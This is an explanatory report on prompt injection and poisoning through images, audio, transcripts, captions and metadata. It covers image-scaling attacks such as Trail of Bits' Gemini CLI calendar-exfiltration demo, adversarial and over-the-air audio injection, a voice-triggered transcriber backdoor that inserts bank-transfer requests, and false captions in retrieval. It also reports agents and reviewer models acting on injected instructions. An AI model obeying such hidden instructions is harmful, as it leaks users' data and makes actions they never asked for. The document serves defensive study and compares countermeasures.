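An image-scaling attack works even if the model makes no errors, because the small copy the model receives does show a wolf, and a more accurate model would only recognise it more reliably. Song and Shmatikov's attack on OCR, by contrast, altered pixels to exploit errors in a particular recognition model.

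### Testing safer ways to resize

Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on a standard image classifier with 600 original photographs, which the system shrank by factors of two to ten. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier recognised the attacker's chosen subject in the small copy and a person looking at the full-sized image saw only the original subject. They checked the second condition with 36 participants.

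Attacks easily met the first condition with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in all three libraries. The lowest success rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear method. The libraries differed on the second condition. When OpenCV or TensorFlow shrank the image more than fivefold, participants missed most of the manipulations. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they noticed every one, because the attacker had to change so much of the original.

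The researchers then adapted the attack to area scaling. It still made the chosen subject appear in the small copy every time, but it had to overwrite much of the full-sized picture. The changes were visible in every case, even when the researchers picked originals that already resembled the target.

Quiring and colleagues designed a filter for developers who have to keep a vulnerable resizing method. Before the image is resized, the filter replaces the pixels that the resizer would use with the median, or middle value, of other nearby pixels. It stopped every existing attack and restored the original classification for at least 99.6% of the manipulated images, while barely reducing accuracy on unaltered images. Attacks adapted to the filter again left traces that participants noticed in the vast majority of cases.

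Area scaling therefore protects a system mainly by making the manipulation visible at full size, which helps only if someone looks. A clerk who uploads a picture might notice something wrong with it, but nobody sees the pictures an agent collects from websites. The tests also covered only classifying photographs, not reading hidden instructions.

Later work refined the earlier findings without overturning them. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) accepts that defences easily block the plain attack, but argues that attackers could combine weaknesses in resizing with small pixel changes aimed at the model. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) presents improved detectors and distinguishes attacks that replace the whole small image from those that alter only part of it. Quiring and colleagues had preferred prevention to detection because a system that detects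 an attack still has to handle the rejected image.

### Calendar data from a harmless-looking picture

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which used the attack for prompt injection. In its examples, instructions that a user could not see in the full-sized image became readable after the product shrank it. The attack worked on Google's command-line tool Gemini CLI, Gemini's web interface and API, the developer platform Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

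In the most serious demonstration, a user gave Gemini CLI a picture that looked ordinary. The tool had no preview, so the user could not see the resized version that the model received. Text in that version caused the agent to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker without asking for approval. The agent sent the data through Zapier, a service that connects applications.

The demonstration depended on a permissive setting. Gemini CLI connects to Zapier through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools. Trail of Bits used the default configuration for Zapier's server, which turned on an option called "trust". According to Gemini CLI's documentation, this option skips every confirmation for that server and is off by default. A user who adopted Zapier's configuration would therefore lose a safeguard that Google's tool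 normally provides.

Neither Trail of Bits' account nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a response from Google or Genspark. Trail of Bits' demonstrations show that several released products were vulnerable, and it says the problem extends far beyond the products it names. It reports no victims and gives no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably the attack worked on each product.

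### How small the copy has to be

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025), one academic follow-up, tested an adaptive version of the attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 20 images. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, while the results section gives 87% and 91% for two variants. The abstract reports that non-adaptive attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time, but the results section doesn't include this comparison. Because of these inconsistencies and the use of a single model, the paper is weak evidence for any particular success rate.

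In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 300 images, each 512 pixels square. They asked four models to describe each image and any text in it. An attack counted as successful if the model reported the hidden instruction in a smaller copy of the image but not at full size. This definition covers only what models read, so some people might have been able to see the instruction in the original.

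| Size of the smaller copy | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The attack worked well only after extreme shrinking. It rarely succeeded at 224 pixels, the input size of several of the older classifiers that Xiao and colleagues examined. Zhao and colleagues call the smallest size a stress test and do not assume that released products shrink images that far.

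The models also seldom acted on the instructions they read. When the researchers put the images on web pages, an agent using Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 68% of cases but took a relevant harmful action in only 4%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30% and 3.7%. The baseline rates of harmful action were 2.3% for Gemini and 1.7% for GPT-4o. Over 300 cases, the increase over baseline is five or six harmful actions per model, which could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues, who did not rely on resizing, found that text in images can have much stronger effects when an attacker adapts the wording to the model.

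Area scaling did not help against these images. In a separate test of defences with 100 images, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without protection and 67% with area scaling. A median filter, image compression, blurring and random masking made no real difference either. This is probably because the instructions were in the broad pattern of light and dark across the picture. Averaging preserves such a pattern but dilutes content that depends on a few isolated pixels. The result does not contradict Quiring and colleagues, who tested a different kind of image.

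Comparing the text at different sizes was more effective. Zhao and colleagues' detector, ScaleGuard, reads the text in the 512-pixel image and in nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. It rejects the image if the smaller copies consistently contain text that the 512-pixel image does not. This reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 manipulated images. After the attacker adapted to the detector once, it reduced the rate from 42.5% to 15% on 40 new images.

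ScaleGuard did not reject any of the 70 clean images in the main test, but with so few images, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 5%. It also has to examine ten versions of every image, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much delay this adds.

### Removing the resizing step

Trail of Bits recommends that systems limit the dimensions of uploads and not shrink images. If the model receives the uploaded pixels unchanged, there is no smaller copy in which new content could appear. This works against attacks that use isolated pixels and those that use broad patterns.

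However, an upload limit on image size has to match what the model can accept. Zhao and colleagues' images were only 512 pixels a side, so an ordinary limit would have let them through, and a later resizing step could still have revealed the hidden instruction. Application developers therefore need to know whether the model provider resizes images after receiving them.

Upload limits also mean that a user has to crop or shrink a 4,000-pixel photograph first, which may make small print unreadable. Shrinking it on the user's own computer could expose the same hidden content, but the user could then look at the smaller file before uploading it.

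If an image must be resized, a method that uses every pixel is better than one that skips most of them. But Trail of Bits warns against looking for the least vulnerable method and relying on it, partly because the attack is not limited to the three common methods it studied. Zhao and colleagues' results support this warning. Area scaling is a sensible default against the original attack, but it doesn't guarantee that a picture will have the same meaning at every size.

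### Showing the user the model's version

Trail of Bits also recommends showing users a preview of the exact image the model receives, including in command-line tools and APIs. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-sized image while the model received the smaller one, so even a careful user would not have seen the image the model received. Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the summary of a later talk on the same research, also lists displaying the processed image among the practical defences.

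The preview has to come from the converter's output. If a web page loads the original and the browser shrinks it to fit the screen, the browser's own resizing method produces a different version. Xiao and colleagues found that mainstream browsers were also vulnerable to image-scaling attacks.

An accurate preview would probably have exposed the instruction in the calendar demonstration if the user had looked before sending the image. Trail of Bits did not test how often users would notice. People may overlook faint text like that in the Comet screenshot even when the preview shows the image the model receives, and they are unlikely to inspect hundreds of attachments. Nobody sees the preview when an agent downloads pictures on its own. In those cases, the application can at least run its text filter on the resized copy, after the conversion.

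### Asking before the agent acts

Trail of Bits considers limits on the agent's actions the strongest defence. Text in an image should not be able to start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit approval. Requiring approval also covers instructions that resizing did not hide. In the calendar demonstration, the agent would have had to ask the user to approve an email unrelated to the picture.

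Confirmation works only if the user has enough information to refuse. A request that names the recipient and lists the calendar entries is much easier to judge than one that asks whether Zapier may continue. Frequent requests encourage people to approve without reading, or to turn on a setting such as "trust". Rules based on where an instruction came from could limit confirmation to riskier cases.

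Some designs take the decision away from the user. The Black Hat summary mentions the action selector pattern, in which the model can choose only from actions the developer has approved in advance. Google's tool has a coarser restriction. According to Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders*, the program does not connect to any MCP servers when the user works in an untrusted folder. That would cut the link to Zapier, but if the user saved a stranger's picture in a trusted folder, it could still reach the model with all the model's tools available.

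As in Saxton's test, limiting what the AI system can do would not correct a false fact, such as a receipt total that changes when the image is shrunk. Asking the user to confirm would help only if the request showed the amount and the user checked it against the original receipt.

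## Speech transcription and audio input

Many voice assistants are cascaded systems, in which a transcriber turns speech into text and passes the transcript to a language model. A direct audio model takes in the sound itself, without a transcript. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) also describes hybrid systems, which take in sound directly but use separate software to speak the reply. For attacks through the input, a hybrid works like a direct model.

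The two designs differ in much the same way as OCR and direct reading do for images:

| | Cascaded system | Direct audio model |
|---|---|---|
| What the main model receives | The transcript | The sound |
| What a text filter can check | The words the model will read | Nothing, unless a separate transcriber runs alongside |
| Evidence of a second speaker | Usually lost | Present in the sound, though the model may ignore it |

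As with OCR, a separate transcriber may recognise different words from the ones the direct model responds to.

### What a transcript leaves out

A plain transcript records the words but not the voice, its direction or its distance. Suppose someone in a kitchen asks an assistant for a ten-minute timer while a television cook says "make it twenty". A person in the room would ignore the television, but the transcript might read "set a timer for ten minutes make it twenty", as if the user had changed their mind.

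The application then usually treats the transcript as the user's message. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes an assistant that puts the finished transcript directly into the language model's prompt. An application that marks web pages and documents as outside content would not mark the cook's words, because they arrive through the channel reserved for the user.

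An attacker can also exploit trust in transcripts by writing a fake one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public attack competition in which one entry put its instruction in an email, inside text that looked like an automatically attached transcript of a voice memo. Entries that hid instructions in ordinary-looking content succeeded in 3.4% of attempts, but probably few of them used a fake transcript.

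An attacker can speak or play a recording near the user's microphone, or alter a sound so that software recognises words in it that people do not notice or understand. Both methods require the sound to reach the device or be in a file that the system processes. An attacker who tampers with the transcription model does not need to supply any sound, because the model adds or changes words when it processes harmless speech. But that attacker needs access to the model before the victim uses it.

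### Adversarial audio before language models

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, trace research on altered sound to 2017 experiments that changed recordings slightly to make speech-to-text systems produce as many errors as possible. From 2018, researchers could make these systems output a sentence of their choice, and some used knowledge of human hearing to hide the changes. Later attacks used one fixed sound that worked with many recordings instead of a new one for each.

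Other researchers exploited the microphone. DolphinAttack (2017) sent voice assistants commands by ultrasound, which people cannot hear but a microphone's electronics can convert into a signal the assistant recognises. NUIT (2023) used sounds near the upper limit of human hearing.

Ma and colleagues applied the fixed-sound method to two direct audio models, adding a few seconds of sound to the start of each recording to make the model return nothing. This worked almost every time on Qwen2-Audio. On IBM's Granite-Speech, it worked on 98.5% of recordings when the model used its simplest method of choosing words, but on only 46% when the model compared several possible outputs. They warn that such a sound could help harmful speech evade moderation, since a text filter would have nothing to check. The researchers needed full access to the models to prepare the sounds, which they added to audio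 files rather than playing in a room.

### A second voice during the user's request

In *Piggybacking on Perception* (July 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues tested whether an outsider could redirect a voice agent while the user was speaking to it. The attacker could only make sounds near the device and had no access to the model or its instructions. The researchers wrote 200 pairs of user requests and harmful instructions, turned them into synthetic speech and combined each pair in one recording. They tested 11 direct audio models with simulated tools, using ten methods that included foreign-language speech, dialect, distorted sounds and ultrasound.

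On average, the agents followed the attacker's instruction in 49.4% of tests, but success depended heavily on the method. Instructions spoken in a foreign language succeeded in 72.4% of tests, while whispered instructions succeeded in only 5.8%. The foreign-language method needs no special signal if the user doesn't understand the language.

The table gives results for five of the models:

| Model | Attack success rate | User's request completed, no attack | User's request completed, under attack |
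|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.1% | 93.0% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 82.0% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 49.6% | 83.0% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 45.1% | 93.5% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.0% | 42.0% | 10.1% |

Flash-Lite's low attack success rate is weak evidence of security, because the model also failed most ordinary requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that models that process audio better may be more vulnerable, but Qwen3-Omni-Flash handled ordinary requests as well as Gemini 3 Pro and followed far fewer of the attacker's instructions. The attacks also disrupted most user requests, which might make users suspicious.

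A language model helped judge whether each attack had succeeded, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the results. The audio behind the figures above was mixed on a computer, so the figures do not measure how well the sounds would carry across a room.

Smaller experiments sent the attack audio through the air. At half a metre, the average success rate was 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device and 28% when it was at a right angle. Foreign-language instructions worked in 10 of 12 cases at two to five metres.

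Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory then used a commercial Doubao AI smartphone to ask about the weather and plan a route. Few noticed the inaudible attacks, which succeeded about 60% of the time but required specialised ultrasound equipment. Participants often noticed distorted sounds. When the attacks used dialect or foreign speech, they tended to notice a voice without understanding the command. In a separate demonstration, an attack made the phone send the user's live location to the attacker.

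The attack can therefore work on a real device in a real room. The success rates apply only to the few devices and rooms tested. The paper does not explain whether the phone transcribes speech before passing it to its main model.

### Recordings with hidden changes

A user may also give an assistant a recording made by someone else, such as a meeting, a podcast or the soundtrack of a video. In April 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker could alter such a recording to control a model's response without knowing what the user would ask (*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*).

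Researchers tested the attack, AudioHijack, on 13 direct audio models. The aims included making a model refuse a request, repeat false information, offer a malicious link or misuse a tool. They tried each altered recording with 100 user requests that they had not used to prepare it. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the aim. SpeechGPT was much more resistant, with rates of 15% to 42%. This is probably because it represents sound with a vocabulary of only 1,000 units, which gives an attacker less room for fine changes.

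The attacker needed the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Many companies publish these for some of their models, and altered recordings prepared on a public model sometimes worked on a commercial service. In tests through the vendors' APIs, the recordings caused tool misuse 58% of the time on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and 65% of the time on Mistral's Voxtral Mini. Recordings prepared on Voxtral Mini also caused tool misuse in 41% of tests on the larger Voxtral Small. These rates overstate the chance that a new recording would work, because the researchers used only recordings that had already succeeded on a local model.

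The claim that people would not notice the changes is based on acoustic measurements. Chen, Wang and colleagues made the changes resemble a room's echo and found little distortion compared with an echoing version of the original. They did not test the audio on human listeners, so it is unclear how often a person would notice the changes.

They also supplied the recordings as files and did not test phones or smart speakers. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, had tried a related attack through the air. They played altered noise from a laptop, recorded it on a phone and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio, another direct model. Noise prepared without accounting for real acoustic conditions never worked. The best-prepared version made the model write the attacker's phrase in all ten runs. The test was small, and the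 model had no tools to act on the phrase.

### A transcriber that responds to one person's voice

An attacker who controls the transcription model does not need to supply any sound. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a tampered model could transcribe most people's speech normally but add an instruction whenever it recognised a particular person's voice. This is a backdoor, a hidden rule that a model learns in training and follows when a certain trigger appears. Earlier audio backdoors generally required the attacker to add a sound or alter the voice, but here the trigger was the victim's normal speech.

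The attacker must be able to fine-tune, or further train, the transcriber. A malicious employee, a compromised supplier or someone who interferes with a company's training process could have this access. The attacker also needs recordings of the target. Krčo and colleagues used two minutes of real speech by the actor Judi Dench and synthetic imitations of her voice. They trained the model first to distinguish speakers and then to link her voice to false transcripts. They tested it on real recordings from sessions they had not used in training.

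In the simplest version, the model replaced everything she said with a fixed phrase. This worked on 90.2% of her recordings with OpenAI's transcriber Whisper and 97.0% with NVIDIA's Parakeet. The false phrase appeared in at most 1.7% of other people's recordings from the same collection. With four other actors as targets, the attack's success rate on Whisper was lower, between 50% and 68%.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained Whisper and Qwen2.5-Omni, a direct audio model used here as a transcriber, to insert a request for a $5,000 bank transfer into their transcripts. They then gave the transcripts, but not the audio, to agents in a simulated bank.

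Krčo and colleagues measured the attack in two stages. The insertion rate is the share of the target's recordings whose transcripts contained the added request. The execution rate is the share of *those transcripts* that led an agent to make the transfer. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of how often the target's speech would cause a transfer:

*P*(transfer) = *P*(insertion) × *P*(transfer | insertion)

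| Agent | Execution rate, Whisper transcripts | Estimated overall rate | Execution rate, Qwen transcripts | Estimated overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 53% | 94.8% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 66% | 70.8% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 45% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 77% | 76.0% | 59% |

These overall rates use the average insertion rates from the paper's results section, 93.2% for Whisper and 77.4% for Qwen. The abstract gives different figures, with the instruction inserted into 96.9% of the target's transcripts and agents acting on it in up to 87.5% of cases. Krčo and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The abstract's figures may come from a single run, since they equal 31 and 28 out of 32, and each run tested up to 32 transcripts. The results section averages three runs, which could differ widely. For GPT-4o with Whisper, the standard deviation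 was 41 percentage points.

The application presented the altered transcript as the user's own message, so an agent that made the transfer was following what appeared to be a direct request. The execution rates therefore don't measure whether agents resist instructions in outside content. A filter could examine the added sentence, but nothing in the transcript would show that the user had never said it, and a label recording that the text came from the user's microphone would still be accurate.

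Ordinary quality checks might also miss the problem. On one standard set of audiobook recordings, the version of Whisper that produced the fixed phrase got 4.2% of words wrong, compared with 3.5% before tampering. On a more varied set, its error rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, which could raise suspicion. But neither set contained the target's voice, and the phrase never appeared in the transcripts.

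### Why more training removed the backdoor from Whisper

Further fine-tuning on correct transcripts almost eliminated the backdoor in Whisper. The researchers tested this with two of the other actors as targets. Beforehand, the backdoor worked on 55% of one actor's recordings and 66% of the other's. Training on unrelated speeches reduced these rates to 2.3% and zero. Training on a collection of interviews reduced both to zero, even when the collection contained neither target's voice.

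The paper does not establish why this worked. A likely reason is that the model lost the link between the voice and the false text as it kept adjusting its parameters to produce correct transcripts. Another experiment suggests that the link was fragile. It depended on how the later stages of Whisper's audio processing represented the speaker, and replacing just one of those stages with its counterpart from a differently trained model could remove the effect.

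The same treatment was unreliable on Qwen2.5-Omni. Training on the unrelated speeches reduced the backdoor's success from 42% to 19% for one actor, but only from 51% to 46% for the other. Training on correct transcripts of the target's own speech removed the backdoor for both, but a company that did not know the target would have no reason to include them. The starting figures for Qwen match those of the fixed-phrase attack, so these tests probably did not cover the bank-transfer version.

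A company that adapts a tampered Whisper model to its own vocabulary or language might therefore remove such a backdoor by accident, but the backdoor would remain if the model were installed unchanged.

### Mistakes that need no attacker

Krčo and colleagues also trained Whisper to reverse the meaning of the target's sentences by adding or removing a negation. This worked in 35% of the recordings where such a change was possible. The altered transcripts contain no new command, and a single one would be hard to distinguish from a transcript with an ordinary mistake.

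Ordinary transcription mistakes can change an agent's actions in the same way. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, gave three transcribers 594 synthetic spoken requests and passed the results to a small language model that chose a tool call. The model chose correctly for 82.3% of the requests when it had perfect transcripts, 74.9% when it had transcripts from Whisper, the best of the three transcribers, and 71.9% when it had transcripts from the worst.

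The usual measure of transcription quality hides which errors matter. Word error rate counts the words that a transcriber substituted (*S*), deleted (*D*) or inserted (*I*) and divides the total by the number of words the person said (*N*):

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

If someone says "set the temperature to 22", transcribing "the" as "a" or "22" as "32" is one error in five words, or 20%, but only the second error changes the temperature.

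Wang and colleagues compared the effects of single changes to the same 210 requests. Changing a number lowered the share of correct actions by 21.9 percentage points, changing a negation lowered it by 25.7, and changing words like "the" lowered it by 2.9. The agents were small models from 2024, so a stronger one might seek clarification of an implausible request. But a temperature of 32 degrees would give it little reason to do so if it had no access to the user's original words.

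Direct audio models avoid some of these mistakes. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) found that a direct model could often identify the intended task from noisy speech when a transcriber had garbled the important words. But in one example it replaced "rap" with "rock", where a correct transcript would have kept "rap". *From Text to Voice* (2026) likewise found that models often chose the right kind of tool call from speech but filled in the wrong details.

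Names, codes and addresses are particularly difficult to transcribe. In *τ-Voice* (2026), transcription errors occurred most often when callers spelled out names or email addresses to prove their identity. In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) used 200 short calls to test whether current voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI could record details such as a phone number or the name of a medicine. A text agent completed every task, but the voice agents recorded the details correctly under all three sound conditions in only 14% to 41% of tasks.

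An accidental transcription error can cause the same harm as an attack that changes a fact. For example, either can lead to a payment of the wrong amount. An accidental error is much less likely to produce a complete new instruction or a particular thief's account number. Because accidental errors are common, a wrong number in a transcript is poor evidence of an attack.

### Checking who is speaking

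Speaker verification compares a voice with a sample the user recorded earlier. In principle, it could stop an assistant from acting on commands from the television or a stranger. Liu and colleagues argue that it is unsuitable as the only defence, because many devices have multiple or temporary users and attackers can imitate voices.

Their own defence needs no earlier sample. It separates the incoming sound into two tracks, checks whether the voices differ and transcribes the quieter track. It blocks the request if that track contains meaningful speech in a different voice. This reduced the average success rate across the ten attack methods from 49% to about 14%. Foreign-language instructions still succeeded in 29% of tests.

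The defence wrongly blocked more harmless requests when there was conversation in the background than when there was only ordinary noise. The rate was at most 1.5% in a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room. The researchers suggest asking the user for confirmation in such places, which would often interrupt people in a busy office.

Checking the speaker's identity would not stop a backdoor triggered by the legitimate user's voice, so Krčo and colleagues tested software that disguises the voice before transcription. This greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate, in some cases to zero. But the rate rose to between 53% and 99% when the attacker included disguised speech in the training data.

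### Keeping the sound beside the transcript

An application that keeps the original recording can run a second, independently developed transcriber on it before a risky action and compare the two transcripts. If tampering made the first transcriber add a request for a transfer, an untampered second one should not add it. Krčo and colleagues did not test this comparison. Transcribers make different mistakes, so an alarm for every mismatch would go off constantly. The check could instead focus on negations, amounts, recipients and added requests, where differences are most likely to change an action. Keeping recordings creates a privacy risk, so the application might delete them after the check.

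Comparing transcripts is less useful when the sound contains the attack, because both transcribers may recognise the attacker's words. For AudioHijack, Chen, Wang and colleagues tried other defences, including checks on the recording and the model's response. A warning in the prompt did little to prevent most of the attacker's aims. Asking the model whether its answer matched the user's request caught only 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings.

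One detector compared how much attention the model paid to the recording with how much it paid to the user's request. It found 93% of the attacks, but only 69% when the attacker adapted to it. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of a commercial service usually do not have.

Sadasivan and colleagues found that simple processing, such as compressing the recording, stopped their attack when the sound was played through the air. They expect that an attacker who knew about the processing could prepare a sound that survives it.

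### Asking the user to confirm

In the AudioHijack tests, Voxtral Mini often requested confirmation from the user before sending an email. As a result, an attack that required it to read a calendar and then email the contents succeeded in 59% of tests, compared with 83% and 95% on the two other models. This protection was inconsistent because it depended on the model's output, but ordinary program code can require confirmation every time.

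Reading details back to the user also reduces accidental errors. When Ray and Barres instructed the voice agents to ask for spellings, repeat each answer and get confirmation, the share of tasks completed under all three sound conditions rose by 14 to 31 percentage points. The calls took 21 to 28 seconds longer, and the best system succeeded in only 54% of tasks.

One reason is that agents do not always correct the errors they find. When the agents chose what to verify, they eventually corrected only 24% to 37% of the errors they checked. Some repeated the mistake or invented a new answer. The simulated callers were also unusually patient and always corrected a wrong answer, which real customers may not do.

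A confirmation request should take its details from the tool call, since a summary of the conversation may omit an added request. Confirming with an on-screen button is safer than saying "yes", because a spoken answer goes through the same microphone and, in a cascaded system, the same transcriber.

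## Captions, alternative text and metadata

A transcript replaces a recording, but some text that reaches a model only describes a file. Suppose someone advertises a kettle on a shopping site. The photograph has a file name and perhaps the date it was taken. The seller writes a title, and alternative text for blind users. The site may also run a captioner that describes the photograph in a sentence. A shopping assistant may receive all this text along with the photograph, or instead of it.

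The attacker's task depends on whether the attacker or a captioner writes the description. A seller can type a false title, but to get a false caption, the seller has to supply a photograph that causes the captioner to produce one.

| Text about a file | Who normally writes it | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Generated caption | A captioning model | Supply a picture that the model misdescribes |
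| Title, tags or alternative text | The page's author or the uploader | Write the text, or edit it where the site allows |
| File or folder name | Whoever made the file | Get the file into the victim's project or upload |
| Camera data | The camera | Edit the data before sharing the picture |
| Source field | The system that supplied the data | Control that system or register as a supplier |

A generated caption can become metadata. *Generating image descriptions using Claude*, by the document software company Nutrient, lists alternative text, catalogues and archive metadata among the uses for image descriptions. If an archive stores such a caption without recording that a model wrote it, later users may take the model's mistakes for a person's description.

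### Which descriptions reach the model

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, Claude does not receive any metadata from the images passed to it. OpenAI tells users that its model does not process an image's original file name or metadata. An instruction in a photograph's camera data should therefore have no effect if the application sends only the picture.

An application can read a file's metadata and add it to the prompt, often for good reasons. A photo archive needs dates and places to answer questions about its pictures, and a coding assistant needs file names to navigate a project.

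The text extractor determines whether alternative text reaches the model. Saxton's extractor dropped it, but Guo and Wei found that instructions placed in alternative text could succeed. False alternative text is also hard for people to notice, because sighted visitors do not normally see it and blind visitors who hear it cannot compare it with the picture.

### Why descriptions get less scrutiny

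Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) point out in *Clouding the Mirror* that language models are likely to treat titles and page descriptions as important context because these summarise a page. In their tests of models that detect phishing sites, instructions in places visitors do not see, including HTML metadata, generally worked better than visible ones.

Someone who cannot replace an image may still be able to change the text beside it, because site owners may also protect images more carefully than text. *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) gives the examples of online shops, news archives and scientific image collections, where the images may be fixed but staff or users can edit the captions.

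Developers may overlook these fields because they look like labels. An application might mark the body of a document as untrusted but put the file name in the developer's own part of the prompt, where the model has more reason to trust it.

### Misleading a captioner through the picture

Altered pictures can make captioning models produce captions chosen by an attacker. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) achieved this in 94% to 96% of tests on one model, using full access to it. Attackers can get such access when a product uses a public model, and *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) notes that many competitive vision-language models are public.

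A false caption matters most when another model acts on it, but few published studies have tested this. The most detailed evidence comes from Wu, Shah and colleagues' *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024). They wrote 200 tasks for agents on a classified-advertising site, a forum and a shopping site. The attacker was an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who could make faint changes to one picture that took up less than 5% of the page as the agent saw it.

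The agent used GPT-4o, which received a screenshot of the page and captions from a separate public captioner. The attacker had full access to the captioner but not to GPT-4o. The attacker's text appeared in 92% of the captions, and the agent reached the attacker's goal in 31% of tests. Some goals required an action, such as adding a product to the shopping cart, while others only required the agent to get a detail wrong, such as a product's colour or price.

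Wu and colleagues separate the captioner's failure from the agent's. For a caption *c*, let *A(c)* be 1 if a model that followed the caption perfectly would reach the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise. The average over all captions,

*λ* = E[*A(c)*],

is the highest success rate the attacker could expect from the captions alone, whichever model reads them. Here *λ* was 0.92 and the actual rate was 0.31, so GPT-4o resisted about two thirds of the misleading captions. The older GPT-4V did worse, with an attack success rate of 67%. A developer who changed only the main model could therefore make the same captioner much more or less dangerous.

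In tests on agents without a separate captioner, the attack succeeded 19% of the time when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and 10% of the time when it used no captions. These rates are lower than 31% partly because the attacker had no access to GPT-4o's internals and had to prepare the pictures on other models. Comparing 19% with 10% is fairer because the attack method was the same, and the difference suggests that captions themselves add risk. One likely reason is that a captioner receives the altered picture alone, while in a screenshot the picture is a small part of the page.

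A smaller experiment supports this explanation. The attack generally worked better when the picture filled more of the screenshot. At every size tested, it worked less well when the page also contained text describing the original picture. Accurate descriptions can therefore protect a model, which is one reason not to remove them all.

### When the checker reads the same caption

Some agents use a second model to review their work and make them try again if they have failed. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a reviewer reduced the attack success rate from 31% to 25% when it received a correct caption, but raised the rate to 36% when it received the attacker's caption. With the attacker's caption, the reviewer approved more of the harmful actions, and sometimes rejected harmless ones and gave advice that pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal.

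Telling GPT-4o to trust the screenshot over the text did not help, nor did telling it to stop if the two conflicted. Paraphrasing the text before GPT-4o read it reduced the attack's success rate only to 27.5%. The attack almost stopped working when GPT-4o described each picture separately and its description replaced any conflicting caption.

That defence was expensive, because 70% of the pages had more than ten images and each image needed its own request. An attacker could also target GPT-4o's descriptions. Pictures prepared on other models had made 38% of them wrong, so Wu and colleagues give 38% as an upper limit on the attack's success rate. All these figures come from models that are now old and do not measure how often current agents would act on a false caption.

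### A false caption beside an unchanged picture

When a system uses metadata supplied with an image, an attacker does not have to make a captioning model produce a false description. In March 2026 Edemacu and Shokri tested this on retrieval-augmented systems that draw on a collection of captioned images. They left every image unchanged and added false captions to the collection.

Suppose a collection contains a photograph of a lighthouse with red stripes, and someone adds a second entry with the same photograph and a caption that describes the stripes as blue. A user asks what colour the stripes are. Edemacu and Shokri describe search systems that give each entry a score:

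score = *α* × (match between question and image) + (1 − *α*) × (match between question and caption)

The number *α*, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the image. With *α* at 0.5, the correct entry might score 0.30 for its image and 0.60 for its caption, or 0.45 overall. An entry with the same photograph and a false caption that matched the question at 0.70 would score 0.50 overall and rank first.

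The false caption, like a false account number in an invoice, contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands would miss it. A person who read it without looking closely at the photograph might accept it.

The experiment used 230 questions from a collection called MMQA and 2,511 from another called WebQA, with one false caption for each question. The attacker knew the question but had no access to the search model or the model that wrote the answer. Each system retrieved one entry for MMQA and two for WebQA. The table gives the results when LLaVA, an open vision-language model, wrote the answers:

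| Questions and search model | Search found a correct entry, no attack | Search returned the false caption | Correct answers, before and after | Answers that matched the false caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMQA, CLIP | 96.5% | 40.4% | 59.6% → 41.3% | 40.1% |
| MMQA, FLAVA | 69.1% | 38.3% | 47.8% → 34.3% | 36.6% |
| MMQA, OpenCLIP | 97.8% | 43.5% | 59.1% → 38.7% | 40.1% |
| MMQA, SigLIP | 15.2% | 86.5% | 37.8% → 11.3% | 73.3% |
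| WebQA, CLIP | 66.1% | 89.1% | 38.3% → 7.9% | 52.4% |
| WebQA, FLAVA | 68.4% | 89.1% | 39.1% → 7.9% | 51.6% |
| WebQA, OpenCLIP | 78.5% | 94.1% | 39.4% → 6.3% | 54.7% |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 15.7% | 11.4% | 34.0% → 29.5% | 24.2% |

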